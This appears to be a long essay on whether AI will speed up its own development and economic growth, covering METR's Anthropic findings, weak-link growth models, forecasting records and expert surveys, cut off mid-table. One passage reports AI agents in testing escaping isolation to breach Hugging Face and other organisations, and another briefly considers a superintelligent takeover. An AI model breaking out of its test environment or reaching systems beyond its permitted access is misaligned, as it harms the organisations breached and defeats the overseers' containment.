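On 5 November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, conducted with access to unreleased models and internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it.

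This is the strongest evidence so far that the loop has a large effect. It also weakens Naam's argument that progress is not accelerating, since he relied mainly on public data. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's public models alone could still fit an unchanged trend apart from one jump, but that the unreleased models make the acceleration clear. Anthropic's earlier estimates were at least 1.5 times and then 1.7 times the old pace.

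But outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the material METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Allowing for such problems, it estimated the true acceleration at between 1.3 and 3 times.

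A doubled pace also doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. That depends on what would happen if other inputs stopped growing, and they are growing very fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If something similar happened at Anthropic, part of the speed-up came from running far more copies of AI, and the number of copies can't keep growing at that rate. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because running models and training them are different uses of chips.

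The latest staff polls put the productivity gain per point close to the 15% threshold. Anthropic's employees told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Claude Fable 5 scored about 21 points more on Epoch AI's index than Anthropic's best model of early 2025. If the internal model scores at least as high as Fable 5, the average gain since early 2025 is at most 13% per point. The last doubling might still have passed the threshold, if it took fewer than five points, but nobody has published the internal model's score. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

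Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and conclude that an explosion is less likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. His comparison is good for the parts of AI research where a computer can quickly check the answer, but less convincing for experiments that take weeks to run on thousands of chips. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that conclusion.

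Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not spread far into other fields. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as making algorithms more efficient, from the broad abilities that raise economic output. AI could improve very quickly at programming and mathematics but slowly at running a factory or judging which drug to test. Faster AI research would then speed up a cure for cancer only to the extent that programming and mathematics had been holding it back.

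## Why bottlenecks slow benefits, and whether they slow harm

Most work consists of tasks that depend on one another, so a huge improvement in one may achieve little. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, despite the quality of its other parts, because cold weather had stiffened a rubber seal called an O-ring. The economist Michael Kremer later named a theory of economic development after that seal. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses the same idea to forecast that AI will speed up economic growth, but only gradually, because people will remain essential to some tasks long after machines have taken over most of the others.

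Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may also bring harm forward, because an attacker needs to break only one of them. If weak links both delay benefits and hasten harm, the dangers of AI could arrive decades before most of its benefits.

### What a weak link does to output

Jones and Tonetti treat the economy as a long list of tasks, all of them essential. Firms can perform each task with workers or machines, and they choose whichever costs less. The tasks combine into total output like this:

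Y = Z × (Σ α_i × Y_i^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

Y is total output, Y_i is the amount of task i that firms perform, and α_i is that task's importance. Z covers other influences on productivity, such as better products. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Output is a kind of average of all the tasks, and when σ is below one, the scarcest tasks count most.

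Suppose there are only two tasks, equally important, and σ is 0.5. If Z is 1, the formula becomes 2 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). When firms perform one unit of each task, output is 1. Doubling the amount of the first task raises output by a third, and multiplying it by a million doesn't quite double output.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. A review of many studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at about that level, while more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. All these estimates are upper limits on σ, because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from workers to machines.

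Computers offer a second kind of evidence. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it became cheaper. Instead, the share of American business income that goes to computing equipment rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. This is good evidence about computers, but it is weaker evidence about an AI system that could do a whole job, because those computers could do only part of most people's jobs.

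### The gain from perfect automation

The model gives a simple formula for an extreme case, in which AI becomes infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes. Write ρ for (σ − 1)/σ, which is negative when σ is below one, and leave out Z. The gain follows in five steps:

- Divide the tasks into those that AI makes infinitely productive, with output X, and the rest, with output R. Then Y^ρ = a × X^ρ + b × R^ρ, where a and b are the importance of each group.
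- In a competitive market, each group's share of total costs equals its share of that sum. If the first group has cost share s, then b × R^ρ = (1 − s) × Y^ρ.
- Let X grow to infinity. Because ρ is negative, X^ρ falls to zero, and the new level of output, Y′, satisfies Y′^ρ = b × R^ρ.
- Combining these two equations gives (Y′/Y)^ρ = 1 − s.
- Solving for the gain gives Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

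Software accounts for about 2% of American output. If σ is 0.5, an infinite supply of perfect software would make the country only about 2% richer. Cognitive work (anything a person could do remotely with a computer) accounts for perhaps a third of output. If σ is 0.3, automating all of it perfectly would raise output by about 18%, by Jones and Tonetti's rounding. The table gives total output as a multiple of its original level.

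| Share of costs that AI makes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Even at 95%, output rises only 3.6-fold if σ is 0.3. But the results in the table depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for tasks that AI can do. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that in Jones's published article, replacing half of all economic inputs raises output by 19%. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2, so Jones appears to have assumed even tighter bottlenecks there.

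The 18% figure also assumes that nothing else changes, but if AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could do something else. If they all moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the amount of labour in those tasks would double, and the same production function would give a gain of about 48%. The true figure would probably be lower, because many accountants would make poor electricians, but 18% is too low for an economy that has had time to adjust.

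### Machines, people and past growth

To forecast growth, Jones and Tonetti first measured how much automation had contributed to it in the past. One of their findings is that replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to growth at first, because firms make the switch when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve much faster than people.

They estimate that since 1950, the productivity of machines at a typical task in American business has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than that of people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already used, the country would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. (A summary of a talk they gave six weeks earlier, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), gave automation credit for "around half" of past growth.)

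By one estimate, machines performed a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, the share of tasks that need people halves every 41 years. In the computer industry, the rate was about 4%, so the share halves every 17 years.

### Two simulated futures

The forecasting model adds a feedback loop. Automation raises output, some of that output pays for research, and the new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. The model uses the idea-production equation described earlier for research, so it already allows for falling research productivity, the objection that the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* raises against explosive growth.

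Two simulations of the model start in 2020. In the first, AI continues the pattern of past automation. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than they would have been with steady 2% growth.

In the second simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks. The model must break down before that date, but growth would pass the 30% threshold as income rose toward infinity. In slides from May 2026, Jones raised the simulation's peak growth rate by 2040 to 13%.

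In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, long-run growth depends on whether the last few tasks are automated. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. If machines take over every task at some date, growth explodes. If the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, growth settles at about 19% a year in the first simulation and explodes in the second.

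In the simulation based on past patterns, all three cases look the same for the next 75 years, so no one could tell from this century's growth figures whether an explosion will follow.

### How far to trust the numbers

Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and its weakest measurement is the share of tasks that machines perform, for which no historical record exists. They considered hiring research assistants to read the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed essential tasks for each industry and estimated how far firms had automated each one, decade by decade. In the instructions they reproduce for the car industry, they told the tool to consider the share of farms that have automated a task, presumably a leftover from the questions about agriculture.

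The results are very sensitive to these estimates. If the true rate of automation was half what the chatbot estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the model mostly fails to explain past growth. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to check its consistency. That would reveal random errors but not a mistake that the chatbot makes every time.

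A tiny change in the rate can also alter the eventual outcome. In the intermediate case, growth explodes if the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ (phi), is above one. They approximate it like this:

Φ ≈ (h + x/(1 − σ)) / g

Here h is the yearly improvement in people's productivity (0.5%), x is the automation rate, and g is the starting growth rate of total output (3%). Φ is just under one when x is 1.7% and reaches one when x is 1.75%. No one could measure past automation precisely enough to tell those rates apart, so the first simulation can't show whether growth will eventually explode. Its forecast for the next few decades is more reliable, because growth accelerates slowly on either side of the threshold.

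The 0.5% for human improvement is a guess that Jones and Tonetti say they reached by introspection. The industry data end between 2017 and 2023, before most firms had tried modern AI. The model therefore works best as a forecast of what happens if AI resembles earlier machines.

### The dispute over explosive growth

In a 2023 review, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even. They think AI workers could restore the feedback between output and the number of workers that faded with the demographic transition, because higher output could fund more AI workers. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model when machines can do everything. The two pairs of researchers differ mainly about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

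The blogger behind Bayesian Investor puts that date much earlier, expecting general-purpose robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti name some tasks that people will probably perform for several more decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. The blogger predicts that by about 2030, AI will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires. After that, shortages of energy and similar resources would limit growth, rather than human labour.

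This forecast depends on how many robots there are as well as how capable they are. If the number of humanoid robots doubled every year from 100,000 in 2026, there would be about 1.6 million in 2030, too few to matter much to the world economy, and 1.6 billion in 2040. Growth of 30% by 2040 is therefore conceivable, but it requires 14 annual doublings, with no long delay in building mines, power stations or factories.

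The dispute is also about what the model leaves out. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests five changes, in response to an earlier version of the paper:

- Aim research at bottlenecks: the model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, but firms have strong reasons to work on whatever limits them most.
- Separate AI research from other research: a single stock of ideas can't represent AI that improves itself faster than it improves anything else.
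- Let AI change the research process: it might help scientists combine earlier work or choose better experiments, so figures from the past could be misleading.
- Add digital workers: companies could increase their number by investing, which would ease the shortage of human labour.
- Let people and machines share a task: AI may make a worker better at a bottleneck task without replacing the worker.

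Aiming research at bottlenecks is less promising than it sounds. Health care, education and building have been expensive for decades, so inventors already had a strong incentive to improve them, and the historical data include the results. Digital workers would not change the model much either, since machines in the model can already replace people within any task. They would matter if they could do tasks that earlier machines could not, but whether they could is the original disagreement.

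Letting people and machines share a task is a more important change to the model. The model assumes that a better computer doesn't help someone whose task still needs a person. But an electrician who can show a chatbot a photograph of old wiring may finish sooner, even though no robot can do the job. If AI helps like this with many of the remaining human tasks, people's productivity at them will rise faster than 0.5% a year and growth will accelerate sooner.

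Slow automation can also accompany fast growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which the share of tasks that people perform falls slowly in the long run, yet growth becomes explosive while wages stagnate. Evidence that jobs are disappearing slowly would not, by itself, rule out explosive growth.

### Lower estimates for the next decade

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less from AI in the near future. In a 2024 paper, he multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect within ten years (about 4.6%) by the average saving on each (about 14%), and estimated that total factor productivity would rise by about 0.66% over the decade. Jones and Tonetti cite this as less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

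They also cite a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's data choices and estimated 0.7 percentage points a year. The two estimates differ by a factor of about ten, so the method leaves the size of the effect very uncertain. The method is reasonable for improvements in existing tasks, but the inputs came from studies of AI tools that are now several years old. Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out faster scientific discovery, which is the basis of Amodei's forecasts.

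Output may be the wrong way to judge those forecasts. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's contribution to health could matter more to people than its effect on economic growth. A drug that prevented Alzheimer's disease might add little to output, or reduce it by cutting spending on care, while giving millions of people years of healthy life.

### More code, few more downloads

Programming is an early test of the weak-link idea, because AI has changed it more than almost any other kind of work. In 2026 Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI tools had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

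If writing code became 2.8 times as fast and the whole job only 1.3 times as fast, the formula given earlier for speeding up one stage of a job implies that writing code took about 36% of the original time. The rest would include deciding what to build, testing it and agreeing on changes. This calculation is generous in treating more code as faster work, since AI can also produce longer programs that do no more than short ones.

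The missing downloads suggest a bottleneck outside the software industry. People have limited time to try new programs, and many of the additional releases may not have been worth trying. AI may eventually help with testing and design, and releases could then catch up. For now, the study fits Jones and Tonetti's account well, even though optimists expected AI to have large, early effects on programming.

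Radiology is similar. Jones recalls that in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and when a machine makes one part of a job cheaper, the parts that still need a person can become more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for drivers, because a machine can take over their whole job.

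### When one link breaks

In the same production function, reducing the supply of an input lowers output much more than increasing it raises output. The table shows how total output changes when the supply of an input that makes up 2% of costs changes, with other inputs fixed and σ at 0.3.

| Change in the input | Change in total output |
|---|---|
| Becomes infinite | +0.9% |
| Doubles | +0.7% |
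| Halves | −3.3% |
| Falls by 90% | −51% |

An attacker who disabled 90% of an essential input could therefore cause harm far greater than the benefit any inventor could bring by improving it. Jones's example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the podcast episode *Our AI Future From Abundance to Apocalypse*, he adds the electricity grid as a target. Such an attack needs only one capability, so it could happen before machines can care for patients or rewire buildings.

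The difference in timing is convincing. The size of the damage is more doubtful, because the calculation assumes that nobody responds. In practice, people use stocks and backups, move workers to the broken link, and find substitutes. Russia supplied more than half of Germany's imported gas before it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and it stopped pumping gas through its main pipeline to Germany at the end of that summer. German output still grew in 2022 and fell by no more than about 1% in 2023, although many people had expected an industrial collapse. Companies adapted by buying gas elsewhere and using less of it.

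Repairs to software can be faster. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping flights and delaying operations in hospitals. Nearly all were working again within ten days. But this was an accident, and the company immediately told its customers how to undo it. An attacker could break several systems at once, including those needed for repairs, such as communications and electricity.

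An attack that does great economic damage may still fall far short of catastrophe. Losing half of output for a week reduces a year's income by about 1%. An attack on infrastructure could kill a tenth of humanity only if it stopped food, water or medicine from reaching people in many countries for months. Weak links make such an attack possible in principle, but most single failures would do far less harm.

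### Bottlenecks for attackers

An attack is also a chain of tasks. Suppose an attacker must complete five steps and has a 30% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 0.24%. If AI made three of the steps certain, the chance would rise to 9%. Bottlenecks would still protect potential victims, since the chance could go no higher until the other two steps became easier, but the attack would be about 37 times as likely to succeed as before.

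Biology is the most important case because a pathogen spreads without further help from the attacker. Producing one also requires skilled manual work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus. Some could use AI models, while the others relied on the internet.

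Access to AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. About 5.2% of those with AI completed them, compared with 6.6% of those without (roughly four people and five, respectively). The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In a pooled estimate, their chance of success at a typical task was 1.4 times that of the other group, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6 times.

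This trial is the best direct evidence that practical skill still limits what novices can do with AI's help. But too few people finished in either group to rule out a moderate effect. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which AI companies have since greatly improved, and it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills and might gain more from advice. If machines took over routine laboratory work, as Amodei hopes, a lack of practical skill would limit both researchers and attackers less.

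Attacks on computer systems involve far fewer physical steps, and AI has already caused incidents of this kind. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI only established on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly.

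These incidents support Jones on timing, because they show that harm can come early. The agents reached real systems while most firms were still working out how to use AI. The incidents also count against Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that companies can control a capable system by restricting what it can reach, because those restrictions failed at two of the companies with the most expertise. But the damage was limited, so the incidents don't show that the harm will be catastrophic. Nobody reported any deaths or a lasting loss of an essential service, and the companies involved found the breaches and responded.

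Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do, but installing the repairs is a bottleneck. A hospital or a water company has to install each one without interrupting its work, while an attacker can use a newly discovered weakness the same day. Where repairs are slow, better AI will probably favour attackers at first, even if it favours defenders once they have caught up on repairs.

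### Harms that bottlenecks delay

The asymmetry between benefit and harm applies mainly to attacks and accidents, not to gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because nobody needs their work. As long as people are the weak link, their work is scarce and firms have to pay for it. In the intermediate version of the first simulation, workers receive more than 60% of income in the long run. When machines can do everything, the owners of capital receive all of it. The bottlenecks that delay abundance would therefore delay this kind of catastrophe by roughly as long.

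A takeover by a superintelligent machine lies somewhere between these cases. The need for factories and laboratories might slow it, but much less if the machine could do enough damage through computer systems or persuade people to do physical work for it.

Jones concludes that governments should use the years before the large benefits arrive to prepare for the risks. Economists often value small reductions in the risk of death at $10 million per life saved. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head in the United States. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of output every year. Jones acknowledges that the calculation works only if the money removes the risk. Nobody knows how much risk a given amount of safety research would remove. He argues that spending much less, about $100 billion a year or a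 third of 1% of American output, is easy to justify.

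## What forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

Jones's case for spending on safety depends on the size of the risks, which has to be forecast. People have often predicted abundance and ruin, and enough of the dates they gave have passed to check how accurate the predictions were.

### Famine, free electricity and thinking machines

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed a few million people that decade. Farmers had adopted new varieties of wheat and rice and used more fertiliser and irrigation, and harvests grew faster than population.

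The economist Julian Simon thought that scarcity would push people to find more of a material or replace it, so prices would fall in the long run. In 1980 he invited Ehrlich to bet against him. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the same metals cost more in 1990 after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. World population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

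Simon's win proves less than his admirers suppose, because metal prices swing so widely that the result of a ten-year bet depends heavily on the starting date. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel and colleagues (2010) reran the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won about 61% of the time. Ehrlich's famine forecast is much stronger evidence against him, because it was wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

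The best-known failed prediction by an optimist is from 1954, when Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". American households now pay about 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, and nuclear power supplies less than a fifth of the country's electricity. In the same speech, Strauss predicted that the next generation would know great famines only from history, fly quickly and safely, and live far longer. He was right about flying and roughly right about famine. American life expectancy has since risen from about 70 years to about 79, a real but modest gain. People remember the speech for its worst prediction, so a list of famous failures will make forecasters look worse than they were.

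Kurzweil attached dates to dozens of his predictions, which allows a fairer test. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009, from his 1999 book, and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade predictions from the same book, and they judged a little over 40% to be true or mostly true. He later repeated this with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and volunteers marked more than half as simply false.

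Some of those forecasts were right about the direction of change but came too early. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 people would be starting to treat automated personalities as companions and teachers. That seemed odd in 2019, but it describes 2026 rather well. This is some evidence that he can predict where technology is heading, but it lends little support to his date of 2045 for the Singularity.

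In *Predicting the future*, a 2008 review in Issues in Science and Technology of an earlier book by Smil, Martin Lewis of Stanford suggests why such forecasts fail. In his view, forecasters extend existing trends as if conditions will stay the same, and their politics or temperament shape what they expect. When the catastrophe or utopia they predicted doesn't arrive, they postpone it to a later date.

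Smil's own forecasts in that book did better, though not all of them. He put the chance of an influenza pandemic within 50 years at close to 100%, and one began the following year. He also thought China might match American defence spending as early as 2020, but it spent about a third as much that year. Lewis criticised him for assuming that birth rates in Europe and Russia would stay low, because they had just risen in France and Russia. They have since fallen again in both countries, so Smil's simple extrapolation has proved more accurate than Lewis's objection.

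### Cautious forecasts that failed

Experts have also greatly underestimated progress, as they did for years with the fall in the cost of solar power. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 7%. The forecasters expected 13% by the middle of 2022 and didn't expect models to pass 50% until 2025. A model from Google passed 50% in June 2022.

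Forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament made a similar error. In 2022, its superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

These cases suggest that forecasters tend to underestimate a technology's measured performance and overestimate how quickly it will change ordinary life. Solar prices fell and mathematics scores rose faster than forecast, while nuclear power did not become as cheap as expected. If that pattern holds, a forecaster could underestimate what AI will be able to do in 2030 and overestimate its effect on the economy by then. But the pattern comes from a few well-known examples, and Ehrlich's famine forecast doesn't fit it, because he underestimated how fast new crops would change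 farming.

### What the record cannot show

Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of human extinction, and survival isn't strong evidence against a moderate warning. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. Survival to 2100, more than 70 years away, would favour the second forecast by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, because the second gave survival a 99% chance and the first gave it 90%.

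Most past long-range forecasts, whatever their subject, were too vague to grade. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old forecasts that could show how accurate people are over ten years or more. He found that few stated precisely what would happen and by when. Fewer still gave a probability, without which a forecast that something "may" happen can't be shown to be wrong.

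One of the better tests of long-range forecasting began in 1988, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock started collecting experts' probabilities for slow political changes over periods of up to 25 years. He and his colleagues reported in 2023 that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would move. Long-range skill is therefore possible for some questions. However, experts had a long history of both subjects to learn from, and there is no such history for superintelligence.

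### From steady gains to a forecast of transformation

Forecasters who want to know whether steady progress will become something much larger usually combine several methods, each with its own weakness.

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases. In roughly 15 decades of modern growth, no leading economy has grown by 30% a year for a decade. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace turns *s* successes in *n* trials into a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2), which here gives 1/17, or about 6% for the next decade. But the rule would give the same 6% for growth of 300% a year, because that has never happened either. The answer also depends on which cases count as similar. Over the past 10,000 years, for example, growth jumped to a new level after the invention of farming and again with industry.

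Extrapolation uses a trend instead of a count. By METR's measure, AI could manage tasks of about 12 hours in early 2026. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated that this length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. At that pace, models would manage tasks of a working month (about 167 hours) around the middle of 2027. If the doubling time returned to its earlier average of about seven months, they would get there in the spring of 2028. Extrapolation gives a fairly definite date for reaching a given task length, but it can't predict what the economy will do then.

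For that, forecasters need either an economic model, such as the one with weak links, or a conditional forecast of what would follow if AI reached a stated level. Conditional forecasts separate how capable AI will become from how much difference it will make, two questions that people often treat as one. Forecasters can then combine the answers by weighting each outcome by the chance that its condition holds.

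### Asking economists and AI experts

The most detailed forecasts of this kind come from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. They paid respondents, who spent an average of eight hours on the survey.

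Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- Slow progress: AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some modern homes.
- Moderate progress: AI handles almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days and writes novels that a publisher would accept. Driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
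- Rapid progress: AI researchers do years of work in months or even days, and no freelance programmer can outperform AI. Robots can wash up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world, faster and more reliably than most people.

The three descriptions cover what AI can do rather than how much it is used, so any of them could be accurate even if laws or habits delay adoption. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as a professional. Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts, looking back from the end of 2030, would choose each description as the closest match.

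On average, the economists gave a 39% chance to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. The table shows the other groups' estimates for rapid progress and each group's median forecasts of annual US economic growth. The last column gives the range from the typical respondent's 10th percentile to the typical 90th percentile.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth in 2045–2049, all things considered | Growth in 2045–2049 after rapid progress | Range after rapid progress |
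|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Even the cautious forecasts in this table are higher than official ones. The economists expected 2.5% growth in the late 2040s, compared with 1.3% and 1.6% in the two long-range official forecasts that Karger and colleagues found. But every group's median was far below the 30% growth that Davidson calls explosive.

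The medians leave out the most extreme expectations. Assuming rapid progress, a quarter of the economists saw at least a 10% chance that annual growth would reach 10%. A quarter of the superforecasters saw at least a 10% chance that it would reach 11.9%, and a quarter of the AI experts saw at least a 10% chance that it would reach 15.9%. A quarter of the AI experts also gave 10% or higher as their central forecast.

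The survey is much less informative about catastrophe. Respondents who thought human economic activity might end could enter growth of minus 100%, but only at the 10th, 50th or 90th percentile, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 9% would never have had to enter it.

### Why they expect so little change

The economists' most common explanation was slow and uneven diffusion. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Others cited ageing populations, falling immigration, trade wars and climate change, or shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Several doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy has sustained it. Some thought rapid progress might even reduce output, through unrest, war or many people leaving work.

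*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, describes the reasoning of respondents whose growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth. They expected scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh all of these obstacles. Some doubted that American output would still be a useful measure, since nobody knows whether statisticians would count production in space or whether the United States would still exist.

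In the rapid-progress scenario, the economists expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for roughly half of the decline, or about 10 million jobs. They also expected the richest tenth of households to own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939. Optimism in Danaher's sense requires the good to prevail, but the economists expected people to be slightly less satisfied with their lives after rapid progress. Americans rated their lives at 6.7 out of 10 in 2024, and the median forecast for 2050 was 6.5.

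The value of these opinions depends partly on who gave them. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only 147 completed the survey, some of whom were later excluded. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of especially well-known economists. Adjusting the results for experience and region made little difference, but the researchers couldn't adjust for other ways in which people willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI might differ from those who weren't. They also suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates because the survey displayed those rates prominently.

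The estimates of AI progress may already be out of date. In February 2026 the Institute asked a separate panel a shorter version of the questions. The median economist on that panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. (The 14% in the table is an average, raised by a few high answers.) The panels had different members, so opinions may not have changed as much as this suggests. AI has clearly improved quickly at programming, though. By early 2026 the best models completed half of METR's 12-hour test tasks, which is close to what the slow scenario describes for the end of 2030. Freelance jobs are messier than test tasks, and household robots remain far behind.

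The economists' growth forecast depends little on how likely rapid progress is. Their median growth forecasts for 2045–2049 were 2.0% after slow progress, 2.8% after moderate progress and 3.5% after rapid progress. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives about 2.6%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28% would raise that by only about 0.15 percentage points, because the economists think even rapid progress would add little to growth.

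### What one more point of growth does

The difference between 2.5% and 3.5% growth compounds over time. Karger and colleagues calculate that the American economy would produce $43.7 trillion a year by 2050 under the economists' overall forecast and $54.7 trillion with rapid progress. The second figure is 25% higher, a gap about as large as the economy's growth between 2016 and the time of the survey. Both figures assume that the growth rate changes steadily between the forecasts for the late 2020s and those for the late 2040s, because nobody was asked about the years in between.

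Applying the same method to the AI experts' median forecasts under rapid progress gives about $71 trillion, roughly three times today's output. Americans would be much richer than their parents, but growth would not be far outside the historical range, since the American economy grew by about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973. A quarter of the AI experts expect growth of 10% a year by the late 2040s, which would make the country very different. An economy that grew that fast from 2025 would produce about $255 trillion by 2050.

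### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

The economist Tom Cunningham reviewed forecasts of AI and growth in October 2025 and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." By his account, people who expect modest growth mostly doubt that very capable AI will arrive soon, and they would expect much faster growth if they thought it would.

Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2045–2049 into four parts:

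| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in the same scenario | 19.4% |
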